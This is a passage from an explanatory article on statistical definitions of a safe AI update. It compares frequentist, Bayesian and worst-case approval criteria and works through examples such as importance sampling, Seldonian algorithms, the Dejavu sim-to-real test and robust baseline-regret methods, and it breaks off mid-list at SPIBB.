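# Probabilistic and worst-case definitions of a safe AI update

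## Three definitions of a safe update

Developers often change AI systems already in use by retraining them on new data, correcting faults, adjusting settings or replacing the model. Any of these changes can make the system behave worse. Before the switch, a reviewer has to decide whether the new version is safe enough to deploy. The reviewer may work for the developer, for a hospital that runs the software, or for a regulator.

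The reviewer wants to know how often the new version will fail in use, but has only test results. Reviewers commonly use one of three definitions of "safe" to turn those results into a decision. A frequentist definition limits how often the approval procedure passes a bad update. A Bayesian definition limits the probability that this particular update is bad, given the results and some prior opinion. A worst-case definition requires the update to be safe in every situation within a stated set. Reviewers who correctly apply different definitions to the same 1,000 tests can reach opposite decisions about the same update.

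### The deployment decision

The *current version* is the system now in use, and the *candidate* is the system that may replace it. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards, both are *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action based on what the system observes. The *safety limit* is the worst performance, or the highest failure rate, that the reviewer will accept.

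A limit can be absolute, such as no more than three failures per 1,000 uses. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose any performance floor. A limit can also be relative to the current version. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) calls an update unsafe if it lowers average performance in the target population compared with the policy it replaces. A relative limit suits a product that already works tolerably well, because nobody has to defend a particular number. It also changes over a series of updates, because each approved candidate becomes the benchmark for the next.

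Deploying a candidate that breaks the limit is a *false approval*. The opposite mistake, refusing a candidate that stays within the limit, keeps users on the older system for longer. Zhou and colleagues account for both mistakes by choosing update times that maximise expected performance while keeping the expected number of unsafe updates within a budget. By contrast, the three definitions restrict only false approvals, so a reviewer who refused every candidate would satisfy all of them.

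The roboticist Scott Niekum gives the formula "Safety = Correctness + Confidence" in his lecture slides. In *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, he defines correctness as meeting or exceeding a measure of performance, and confidence as a guarantee of correctness. In these terms, the safety limit determines what counts as correct, and the three definitions differ on confidence.

### What each definition requires

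Let θ be the facts, unknown to the reviewer, that determine how the candidate performs. In the simplest case, θ is the candidate's true failure rate. Let r(θ) be the candidate's failure rate given θ, and let L be the safety limit. The candidate is unsafe when r(θ) > L. If the limit is relative, L is the current version's failure rate under the same θ. Let D be the test data. The *error level* δ is the highest probability of a false approval that the reviewer will tolerate, often 5%.

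The *frequentist guarantee* is a condition on the approval procedure:

Pr(approve | θ) ≤ δ, for every θ with r(θ) > L.

The probability here is over the data. Whether the candidate is safe is fixed but unknown, and the reviewer imagines repeatedly drawing fresh test data. If the candidate is unsafe, at most a fraction δ of those draws may lead to approval. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, write the same idea as Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. Here a is the whole learning procedure, a(D) is the system it produces from data D, the only random quantity, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with values above zero counting as unsafe. Their procedure may also return "no solution found", in which case the current version stays.

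The usual tool is an *upper confidence bound*, a number calculated from the data by a fixed method. Whatever the true failure rate is, the bound is at or above it in at least 95% of repeated samples. The share of samples in which this happens is the method's *coverage*. If the reviewer approves a candidate only when the bound is at or below L, an unsafe candidate can be approved only when the bound is below its true failure rate, which happens in at most 5% of samples.

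It is a mistake to read a successful result as "there is a 95% probability that this candidate is safe". Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this the fundamental confidence fallacy and give a deliberately silly counterexample. Their procedure takes two measurements of a continuous quantity and reports an interval containing every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. It captures the true value in exactly half of all samples, so it is a valid 50% procedure, yet anyone who looks at the interval knows for certain whether it contains the true value. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found such misreadings common even among people with long research experience.

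The frequentist needs no prior opinion about the candidate, but does need test data that resembles future use. Thomas and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that their guarantees become approximate if the environment does not match their model, which assumes the environment is stable over time. They also use separate data to choose a candidate and to test it. If a reviewer tests two candidates on the same data, each at level δ, and deploys whichever passes, the probability of a false approval can be as high as 2δ.

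The *posterior guarantee* turns the conditioning round:

approve only if Pr(r(θ) > L | D) ≤ δ.

Now the data are fixed, since the reviewer has them in hand, and the truth carries the probabilities. The reviewer starts with a *prior*, which gives each possible truth a probability before the test. Multiplying each prior probability by the chance of seeing the actual data under that truth, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the *posterior*. With only two possible truths, one unsafe and one safe, the calculation shortens to

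posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the candidate is unsafe divided by their probability if it is safe.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this formula to tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output from a model, and derives the approval threshold from how bad each kind of mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is C times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the reviewer should deploy when the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to C, so δ = 1/(1 + C). A 5% threshold therefore fits someone who thinks a false approval is 19 times as bad as a needless delay, and a ratio of 100 lowers the threshold to about 1%.

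A posterior probability is useful to the extent that it is *calibrated*. For example, about 5% of the updates to which the reviewer assigns a 5% chance of being unsafe should turn out unsafe. Lee, Nicholls and Ryder (2018), in *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets*, define the coverage of a Bayesian interval by assuming that the true value is drawn from the user's prior and that the data follow the user's model. Neither assumption is reliable in practice. Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, note that calibration often fails when the model is wrong. A prior that doesn't match the updates developers actually submit similarly harms calibration across many decisions.

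Thomas and colleagues considered a belief-based definition in 2019 and rejected it, partly because a procedure that searches a large collection of possible systems for one it "believes" safe may have a high chance of returning an unsafe one. When the belief comes from ordinary confidence bounds, that chance can reach δ times the number of systems, so with δ at 5%, a search over 20 systems can leave no guarantee at all. A Bayesian can reply that a true posterior already takes all the data into account, so if it gives every acceptable candidate at most a 5% chance of being unsafe, the one the reviewer picks also has at most a 5% chance, however long the search. This is correct, but it depends entirely on the prior, and frequentists object that nobody can be sure the prior is right.

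The *worst-case guarantee* contains no probabilities:

approve only if r(θ) ≤ L for every θ in U.

U is the *uncertainty set*, the collection of environments, user populations or parameter values that the reviewer wants to cover. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) uses the relative version, in which the new policy must do at least as well as the current one under every model in the set. Once U is chosen, nothing is random, so a remote possibility in the set counts as much as a likely one. The guarantee depends on U containing the truth, so it may not apply to the real world if the set is too small. If the set is too large, no candidate will pass.

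The frequentist formula also contains the words "for every θ", so it is easily confused with the worst-case definition. *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) describes a related idea, the minimax rule, which has the lowest worst-case risk over possible truths. That risk measures the *procedure's* average performance over data. A frequentist reviewer can therefore accept a candidate that would be terrible under some θ, provided that the tests would usually have exposed it under that θ, whereas a worst-case reviewer rejects the candidate if that θ belongs to U.

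### One candidate, 1,000 clean trials

Suppose the safety limit is a failure rate of 0.003, δ is 5%, and the candidate gets through 1,000 independent trials without a failure.

A candidate with failure rate p survives one trial with probability 1 − p, and all 1,000 with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The exact 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.00299.

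This is the Clopper-Pearson bound for zero failures. The "rule of three" approximates it by dividing 3 by the number of trials, which gives 0.003. The exact bound is just under the limit, so the frequentist reviewer approves. A candidate exactly at the limit would pass with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or 4.96%, and anything worse would pass less often. With only 997 clean trials the reviewer would have refused, and one failure among the 1,000 would have raised the bound to about 0.0047. The test also often rejects good candidates. One with a true failure rate of 0.001, a third of the limit, would produce a clean record only 37% of the time.

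Now take a Bayesian reviewer who thinks only two failure rates are plausible, 0.004 (unsafe) and 0.001 (safe), and who has seen enough disappointing updates to put 80% on the first. The weights after the test are

unsafe: 0.80 × 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.80 × 0.0182 = 0.0145

safe: 0.20 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.20 × 0.3677 = 0.0735

and the posterior probability of "unsafe" is 0.0145 / (0.0145 + 0.0735) = 16.5%. That is more than three times the 5% threshold, and the reviewer refuses.

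A test with a false-approval rate below 5% can still leave a 16.5% chance that an approved candidate is unsafe, because the frequentist figure is a share of the unsafe candidates and the Bayesian figure is a share of the approved ones. Under this prior, 800 of every 1,000 candidates would be unsafe and 200 safe. Between 14 and 15 of the unsafe ones would pass, which is 1.8% and well within the frequentist's limit. Between 73 and 74 of the safe ones would also pass. The test would therefore approve about 88 candidates, of which 16.5% would be unsafe.

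With the prior weights swapped, the products are 0.20 × 0.0182 = 0.0036 for unsafe and 0.80 × 0.3677 = 0.2942 for safe. The posterior chance of "unsafe" drops to 0.0036 / 0.2978 = 1.2%, and the reviewer approves. The decision changes at a prior of about 52% on the bad rate. Two reasonable people could easily hold priors on either side of that, and the test result can't settle which prior is right. More testing narrows the gap. The sceptic with the 80% prior would approve after 1,440 clean trials.

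The worst-case reviewer asks who took part in the trials. Say 900 came from one group of users, A, and 100 from another, B, and nobody knows what share of future users B will make up. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, studied this problem for models that learn from data on many people's devices, where the people who supply most of the training data may not be typical of those who later use the model. Their answer is to judge a model by its largest expected loss over every mixture of the groups. For failure rates r_A and r_B, and a share λ of users from B, that means

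max over λ of [(1 − λ)r_A + λr_B] = max(r_A, r_B),

because a weighted average is never larger than its largest member. If every mix is possible, the candidate has to meet the limit in each group separately. For B the 95% bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295,

nearly ten times the limit, and the reviewer refuses. Even group A, with 900 clean trials, has a bound of 0.0033 and would fail by itself. Approval would take 998 clean trials from each group.

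This caution is justified. Suppose the candidate never fails for A and fails 2% of the time for B. It would still pass all 100 of B's trials with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. B made up 10% of users in the test, so the overall failure rate there is 0.002, which is within the limit, but if B grows to half of all users the rate rises to 0.01. The frequentist's bound of 0.00299 was valid only for the mix of users in the test. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one mix of inputs places no upper bound on the failure rate for another mix unless some assumption links the two. Here the assumption is that future users will come from the same two groups and that each group's failure rate will not change.

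The calculations also treat the trials as independent, but trials in a test set often are not. Prompts for a language model, for example, tend to come in families of near-copies. Under the correction Kaur describes, with families of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between their members, 1,000 trials would count as only about 526 independent ones, and the rule of three would then give roughly 0.0057. This adjustment is rough, but it is enough to change the frequentist approval to a refusal.

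### Mixed forms

The worst-case refusal above was partly probabilistic. The reviewer allowed for every user mix without giving any of them a probability, but took the figure of 0.0295 from a confidence bound. Most "robust" methods in reinforcement learning that learn their uncertainty sets from data combine the two approaches in this way. The reviewer builds a set U that contains the truth with 95% confidence, then approves only if the candidate is safe throughout U. If the candidate is in fact unsafe, the reviewer can approve it only when the truth lies outside U, which has a probability of at most 5%. A worst-case check over such a set therefore gives a frequentist guarantee. The plain frequentist approval is also equivalent to a worst-case check, over all failure rates from 0 to 0.00299.

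The set can also come from a posterior. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) prove two versions of one result for policies whose environment is uncertain. In both, with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case performance over the set is no better than the policy's true performance, so it can serve as a cautious estimate. In the first version, the set is a confidence region, the data are random and the probability is conditional on the true environment, while in the second, the set comes from a Bayesian model, the true environment is random and the probability is conditional on the data. Only the second guarantee depends on a prior, and someone who knows only that a developer checked "the worst case at 95%" cannot tell which guarantee they have. Petrik and colleagues also allow sets that come from either statistical bounds or domain knowledge, and a set based on domain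 knowledge may have no probability corresponding to the 95%.

A reviewer can also take a worst case over priors. In the example, if the reviewer will say only that the prior weight on the bad failure rate is between 20% and 80%, the posterior chance of "unsafe" after 1,000 clean trials is between 1.2% and 16.5%. A reviewer who requires the posterior guarantee for every prior in that range refuses the update at that point and, like the sceptic, approves it after 1,440 clean trials.

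## Testing a new policy on data from the old one

The frequentist reviewer in the last section had 1,000 trials of the candidate. For a policy that doses insulin or steers a robot, running an untested candidate 1,000 times may be the risk the reviewer wants to avoid. High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, instead tests the candidate on data collected while running the current version. It is the standard way to give a policy a frequentist guarantee, and its safety limit is a performance floor.

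### From logs to a decision

The records are *trajectories*. A trajectory is one complete run, with what the system observed, what it did and what reward followed at each step. The rewards, added up and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, give the trajectory's *return*, and a policy's performance is its average return. The procedure then has six steps:

1. Run the current version and log its trajectories, including the probability with which it chose each action.
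2. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
3. Use the training set to pick one candidate.
4. Reweight the returns in the test set to estimate how the candidate would have done.
5. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance.
6. Deploy the candidate if the bound reaches the floor. Otherwise keep the current version.

For each policy it considers, the search in step 3 predicts the bound that the test set will give in step 5. It then picks the policy with the best predicted performance among those likely to pass. With few trajectories, the search overfits and finds a policy that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues limit this by mixing the candidate with the current policy and using cross-validation to decide how far the candidate may move from it. A failed test wastes time but does no harm, because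 the test set played no part in choosing the policy.

Splitting the data wastes some of it. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) avoids the split for one-step decisions, such as whether to send a user a text message. It selects policies by a rule that no single record can affect much, then widens the confidence bounds to account for the dependence that remains. On real messaging data, this raised the detection rate for acceptable policies by up to 300%.

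### The importance weight

The test set records the current policy's behavior, but the reviewer wants to know the candidate policy's average return. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving more weight to trajectories that the candidate would produce more often than the current policy would.

Under a policy π, a trajectory τ with observations s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, … has probability

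P(τ | π) = d(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

Here d is the chance of the starting situation and T is the chance that the environment moves to the next one. Neither depends on the policy. The candidate's performance is

Σ P(τ | new) R(τ) = Σ P(τ | old) × [P(τ | new) / P(τ | old)] × R(τ),

which is the average, over trajectories of the *old* policy, of the return R(τ) times the ratio in brackets. In that ratio d and every T cancel, leaving the importance weight

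w(τ) = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × [π_new(a₂ | s₂) / π_old(a₂ | s₂)] × …

So the reviewer needs the action probabilities of the two policies and nothing about how the environment works.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses two junctions, each either slowly or fast. The current version goes fast with probability 0.2 and the candidate with probability 0.4. If the robot crosses both junctions fast, it tips over and the return is 0.

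| Crossings | Chance, current | Chance, candidate | Weight | Return | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 0.28125 |
| One fast | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Both fast | 0.04 | 0.16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The current version's performance is 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.75 = 0.56. Averaging the weighted returns with the current version's probabilities gives 0.64 × 0.28125 + 0.32 × 1.125 = 0.54, which is exactly the candidate's performance. The reviewer can therefore learn that the candidate is slightly worse than the current version without running it.

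A real log is only a sample, however, and there is a 1.7% chance that 100 logged trajectories include no double-fast run. If such a log had 66 slow runs and 34 mixed ones, the candidate's estimate would be 0.568, above the floor of 0.56. The confidence bound is meant to guard against unrepresentative samples like this one.

### Exact and approximate bounds

The exact bound in the 2015 procedure is

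X̄ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where n is the number of test trajectories, and X̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the weighted returns after any value above c has been cut down to c. A twentieth of the test data goes to choosing c. Cutting large returns can only lower the estimate, so it errs on the side of caution. The bound holds at every sample size, whatever the distribution of the returns.

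The exact bound is also very wide. In the robot example, with 100 trajectories in exactly the expected proportions and c at 1.125, the estimate is 0.54 and the exact 95% bound is 0.33. Student's t-test, which assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, gives a bound of 0.47. The bootstrap instead redraws samples from the data 2,000 times to see how much the average moves. Thomas and colleagues call the procedure "semi-safe" when it uses either the t-test or the bootstrap, since each relies on a reasonable but false assumption.

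To see how false, they drew artificial data with the heavy upper tail typical of weighted returns, computed each kind of 95% bound, and counted how often it came out above the true average. In 100,000 repetitions at each sample size, the exact bound never did. The t-test's error rate was low for small samples and rose towards 5% as they grew, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5%. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same test with a million repetitions and found that the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%. The exact bound therefore gives a reviewer far more protection than the 5% error rate they asked for, but needs more data to do so. The t-test's low error rate here also depends on the direction of the bound. With the same heavy tail, an *upper* bound on a cost would tend to be too low.

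### The 2015 experiments

Thomas and colleagues tried the procedure on a 4 × 4 grid maze, on Mountain Car (a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill) and on a simulation of targeted advertising that used data from a Fortune 20 company. They set δ at 5% and the floor at the initial policy's estimated performance.

For a single update on Mountain Car, the exact version never changed the policy with 50 trajectories. It found improvements with 900, or with 400 when cross-validation guided the search. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions reached an optimal policy in that one update. In runs with repeated updates, the bootstrap version found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. Conservative policy iteration, an older method with a theoretical safety analysis, needed more trajectories to make one change in the maze than the whole experiment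 used.

There were no wrong approvals in the maze or the advertising problem, and the rate in Mountain Car was below 0.6% for every version. These figures are weaker evidence for the guarantee than they look. The advertising results average only ten runs, and ten runs without an error cannot rule out an error rate of one run in four. The repeated-update runs also used a variant that keeps its old test data after each change of policy, so earlier test results influence later candidates. The proof covers that variant only up to the first change. Finally, a wrong approval requires a bad candidate, so even a poor test will make few mistakes if the search mostly proposes good policies.

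### Constraints other than performance

A floor on average return is a narrow idea of safety, because an insulin controller could raise its average score while causing more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. The 2019 definition by Thomas and colleagues covers such cases, since its measure g can be anything undesirable that a user can estimate from data. It also allows several constraints, each with its own error level. Thomas and colleagues called algorithms that satisfy it *Seldonian algorithms*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, and "quasi-Seldonian" when they use approximate bounds. The user does not have to know which policies are dangerous. A medical researcher could mark the past blood-sugar traces that went too low, and the algorithm would look for a policy that does not make such traces more frequent.

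In their first experiment, they predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades too high for men and too low for women, and the average errors differed by about 0.3 grade points on a four-point scale, according to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page. The Seldonian versions met a requirement to keep this gap within 0.05 with roughly 95% confidence.

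In a second experiment, classifiers predicted whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness and with 250 trials at each training set size. The Seldonian classifiers violated their constraint in fewer than 5% of trials throughout. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one definition, and on small training sets they often violated even the ones they were designed for. The tradeoff was that, on small training sets, the Seldonian classifiers sometimes predicted less accurately and often returned no solution.

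The insulin experiment used a detailed simulator of human metabolism and 200 trials. An ordinary learning algorithm whose objective penalised low blood sugar still often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found safe improvements with between one and five months of data. It compared only a handful of candidate solutions, so it could t-test all of them on the same records instead of splitting the data, using a stricter significance level to account for the number of candidates.

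### Bounds that hold at every sample size

These tests fix the amount of data in advance. A reviewer whose candidate narrowly fails will want to collect more data and test again, but each repeat gives an unsafe candidate another chance to pass. A bound with a 5% error rate at one sample size therefore has a higher error rate over repeated tests. A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds that hold at all sample sizes together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the reviewer can check the result after every trajectory and stop at any time.

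One way to build such a sequence uses an imaginary gambler. Let Y₁, Y₂, … be independent results between 0 and 1 with an unknown average μ, and suppose the reviewer wants to know whether μ could be as high as m. The gambler starts with one unit of capital and bets, before each result, that it will fall below m:

Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ(m − Yₙ)).

The stake λₙ may depend only on past results and may not exceed 1/(1 − m), so the gambler can never go into debt. The game is fair if μ equals m and is against the gambler if μ is higher. In either case, the chance of the capital *ever* reaching 1/δ is at most δ, a result from 1939 known as *Ville's inequality*. If the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ, every run that gets there ends with at least that much capital. The average final capital over all runs cannot exceed the starting unit, so at most a fraction δ of runs can reach 1/δ.

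With δ at 5%, the reviewer rules out every m for which the gambler's capital has reached 20. The largest remaining m is the upper bound on μ.

We can apply this to the clean trials of the last section by setting m to the limit of 0.003 and counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. If the gambler stakes the maximum, each clean trial multiplies the capital by 1/0.997, and the capital passes 20 on the 998th trial, exactly when the ordinary bound would have allowed approval. But a single failure reduces the capital to zero, and it can never recover. If the gambler stakes half the maximum, a failure halves the capital and betting can continue, but approval then takes 1,993 clean trials.

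### Dejavu: candidates from a simulator

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) applies this construction to policies trained in a simulator. Simulator training is cheap and harms nobody, but a policy that stays within its limit in simulation may exceed it in the real, or production, environment. The paper's method, Dejavu, tests each candidate on trajectories the current policy generated in production.

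Safety here is a ceiling on cost. Each step has a cost cₜ between 0 and c_max, later costs count less by a discount factor γ, and the candidate is safe if its average total cost is at most L. For each logged trajectory, Dejavu computes

X = Σ γᵗ × min(wₜ, w_max) × cₜ, over the first H steps,

where wₜ is the product of the action ratios up to step t only. Later actions cannot affect an earlier cost, so leaving them out removes noise. The betting construction, with stakes capped at half the maximum, turns these values into an upper bound Uₙ that holds at every n. Dejavu approves the candidate as soon as

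Uₙ + γᴴ c_max / (1 − γ) ≤ L.

The second term allows for costs after step H. In two of the experiments, which used a discount of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, this term is about 0.004, while the limits are 5 and 8. If the condition fails, Dejavu collects another batch from the current policy and checks again, until it uses up its data allowance or progress looks too slow. Each test's error level is a share of a single total set for the system's whole lifetime.

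The proof makes four assumptions:

- Costs never exceed a known maximum.
- The cumulative weight wₜ never exceeds the known cap w_max.
- Nobody trains or chooses the candidate using production data, or test results, from the current policy.
- The initial policy is safe, either by construction or because it passed a test on its own trajectories.

The test's guarantee does not depend on the simulator's accuracy, because the candidate is fixed before the test, its action probabilities are known, and the costs come from production. A bad simulator can lead to any number of unsafe candidates, but each will pass with probability at most δ.

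A bad simulator does affect the margin between the candidate's true cost and the limit. If the simulator is too optimistic, a candidate that looks well below the limit in training may be only just below it in production. Tangri and Calliess prove that the expected amount of data grows at least in proportion to one over that margin. Their running-robot task has a limit of 5, while X can be as large as 272. At a 5% error level, their formula gives an expected minimum of about 1,600 trajectories for a candidate with a true cost of 4, and about 400 for one with a true cost of 1.

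### Results on three benchmarks

In HalfCheetahVelocity, the running robot incurs a cost whenever it exceeds 3.21 metres per second. In PointGoal, an agent must reach a target while avoiding 16 hazard zones, and in IcyLake it crosses a small grid with icy tiles. Tangri and Calliess deliberately made each simulator inaccurate. For example, the production robots had motors 10% to 30% stronger than the simulated ones. They ran each method 20 times per task and allowed Dejavu a 10% chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy.

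Dejavu stayed within that allowance on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. High-confidence policy improvement was also safe but hardly changed its initial policy. SPiDR, which trains against a range of simulators and deploys without a test, was safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. It was first tuned on a few production runs for each task, as its developers recommend. Constrained policy optimisation, which learns directly in production, earned the most reward but often broke the limit.

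Dejavu and the 2015 method differ in both their candidates and their tests. Each of Dejavu's candidates came from about four million simulated steps, while the older method proposed a single small step learned from a fifth of its production data. Some of Dejavu's advantage therefore probably comes from better candidates rather than the better test. With 20 runs per task, even a perfect record would show only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

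The second assumption causes more trouble. Capping large values was cautious in the 2015 procedure because it lowered an estimate of *reward*, but in Dejavu it lowers an estimate of *cost*, so the candidate looks safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess provide a way to check for this. Without a cap, the weights at any step average exactly one, so the average of the capped weights shows how much the cap has removed. That average was 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for PointGoal and 0.98 for IcyLake, so the assumption failed on all three tasks.

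They also prove an upper bound on the resulting error. If those averages applied at every step, the hidden cost could be as high as 20 for the running robot (against a limit of 5), 8 for PointGoal (limit 8) and 1.3 for IcyLake (limit 1.4). The actual error is probably much smaller, since it reaches the bound only if the trajectories that hit the cap incur the maximum cost at every step. Still, the theorem does not cover these runs, and the evidence for their safety is their observed record. Capping each step's ratio separately would be worse, because with a cap of one, the estimate misses any increase in cost over the current policy.

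### Long horizons, missing actions and a changing world

Importance weights vary more as trajectories grow longer. In the robot example, each extra junction multiplies the average squared weight by 0.8 × 0.75² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.25, so it reaches about 87 after 20 junctions and about five billion after 100. The weights still average one, but that average increasingly depends on a few huge values that an ordinary log will not contain, while nearly all the others are close to zero. In a small grid maze, Thomas computed 500,000 weighted returns, and 357,160 of them fell in the lowest column of the histogram.

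In practice, good candidates fail the test. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2021) trained policies on Mountain Car independently of the policy that had produced the data, so the two could differ a great deal. Bootstrap bounds from importance weights never showed that a new policy was better. Bounds from a learned model of the environment did, but they depend on the model being right, which importance sampling does not require. Tangri and Calliess instead penalise candidates during training for moving away from the current policy. The insulin experiment avoided the long product of ratios by drawing one dosing policy at random for each day and following it, so each day's record needed one ratio for the draw rather than one for every dose.

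A current policy that never takes some action leaves no evidence about it. Suppose the delivery robot had always crossed slowly. Every logged run would then have weight 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the candidate's estimated performance would be 0.18 when the truth is 0.54. That is a valid lower bound on performance, but too low to be useful. The same method would dangerously underestimate harm, because it would estimate that the candidate never tips over when it does so in 16% of runs. Dejavu's second assumption excludes this case, since the weight would be infinite. Cho and colleagues require the logged policy to give every option at least some minimum probability for every user, and part of the margin in their exact bound is inversely proportional to that minimum. The current version therefore has to take the questionable actions occasionally, which is easy to accept for text messages and much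 harder for insulin.

The terms d and T cancel only if they are the same in the logs and in deployment, so this approach assumes a stable environment. Thomas and colleagues noted that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day because users change. Tangri and Calliess assume independent trajectories in a fixed environment and leave changing environments to future work. Dejavu increases the risk from such changes by reusing data. After a refusal, it keeps the old trajectories for the next candidate, so the longer the current version stays in place, the older some of the evidence becomes.

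## Guarding against every environment the data allow

Importance sampling needs no model of the environment, but its weights become useless on long tasks. A reviewer can instead use the log to estimate how the environment works, then calculate how any policy would do in it. The estimate will be wrong in places, especially for actions the current version rarely took. Worst-case methods for safe policy improvement therefore consider every environment reasonably consistent with the log, and require the candidate to do at least as well as the current version in all of them.

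### The set of possible environments

These methods describe the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which has a list of states, a list of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. This chance depends only on the present state and action. A policy's performance ρ(π, M) is its expected total reward in environment M, discounted as before by a factor γ just below one.

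The estimated probabilities T̂ come from counting. If a delivery robot crossed a junction fast 50 times and tipped over twice, the estimated chance of tipping over there is 4%. Petrik and colleagues put a margin e(s, a) around each estimate. Their uncertainty set U contains every environment in which

Σ |T(s′ | s, a) − T̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ e(s, a), for every state s and action a,

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The sum can't exceed 2, a value it reaches when the two distributions have no outcome in common. If the margins come from data, they are

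e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) × ln(|S| |A| 2^|S| / δ) ),

where N(s, a) is the number of times the log shows action a in state s, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With these margins, U contains the true transition probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses a standard inequality to show that each estimate misses by more than its margin with probability at most δ / (|S| |A|), and then adds up these chances over all the state-action pairs.

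The margins are wide. For a 5 × 5 grid with four actions and δ at 5%, the formula gives √(49.9 / N), which is above 2 until the log has 13 examples of the action in that state, so the first 12 examples rule out nothing. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 5,000 examples for each of the 100 state-action pairs.

### The smallest improvement

Petrik and colleagues choose the policy π that solves

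max over π of min over M in U of [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_old, M)].

The method scores each policy by its smallest improvement over the current version across all environments in the set U, then picks the policy with the highest score. The current version scores zero, so the highest score is never negative. If U contains the true environment, the chosen policy performs at least as well as the current version.

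The subtraction comes before the minimum, so both policies are evaluated in the same environment. A more familiar test compares the candidate's worst result over the set with the current version's best result, and approves the candidate if its result is at least as high. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which this test fails. In the first state, nothing is uncertain and the candidate's action earns 1 more than the current version's. Both policies then reach a second state and take the same action, which could yield +10 or −10 given the logged data. The test rejects the candidate, although it earns 1 more than the current version in either case.

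| | Second state yields +10 | Second state yields −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 10 | −10 |
| Candidate | 11 | −9 |
| Improvement | 1 | 1 |

The candidate does better than the current version by 1 in either environment, yet the familiar test compares the candidate's worst result, −9, with the current version's best, +10, and rejects it. The current version would fail the same test as a replacement for itself. Comparing the worst result of each policy would approve the candidate, since −9 is above −10, but it would also approve a policy that earned −9 in both environments. That policy would do 19 worse than the current version in the second environment, where the current version earns +10.

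The policy with the best guaranteed improvement may have to randomise. Suppose one change improves performance by 1 in the first of two possible environments and by 0 in the second, while another change does the reverse. Neither change guarantees an improvement, but a policy that chooses between them by tossing a coin gains 0.5 on average in each environment. An organisation that insists on deterministic rules, as courts and hospitals often do, would have to give up this guaranteed average gain.

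Petrik and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large instance in a reasonable time. Even finding the smallest improvement for one fixed candidate, which is all a reviewer would need to check, is NP-hard. This is because the worst environment has to be both bad for the candidate and good for the current version, and changing one transition can affect how both perform.

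Their practical, approximate algorithm assumes that the transitions following the current version's actions are known exactly. The current version's performance is then a constant, and the rest is a standard problem that computers solve quickly. They argue that the assumption is reasonable because the log usually consists of the current version's actions. They tested the algorithm on simulated customers moving through a website, averaging 40 runs, and on a battery that buys and sells electricity, averaging five. On the website task, optimising for the estimated model could produce a version much worse than the current one when data were scarce, while the practical algorithm reliably improved on the current one. It also did best in most of the battery comparisons.

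In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) object that if the current version sometimes takes each available action in every state, the algorithm sets every margin to zero and relies entirely on the estimated model. They add that the algorithm needs a further safety test to keep its guarantee, and that this test consistently failed in their experiments.

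### Copying the current version where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues gave up on finding the best policy over the whole set. Their method, SPIBB, changes the current version only where the log has enough examples:

1. Choose a threshold, N_min, and mark every state-action pair with fewer than N_min examples in the log.
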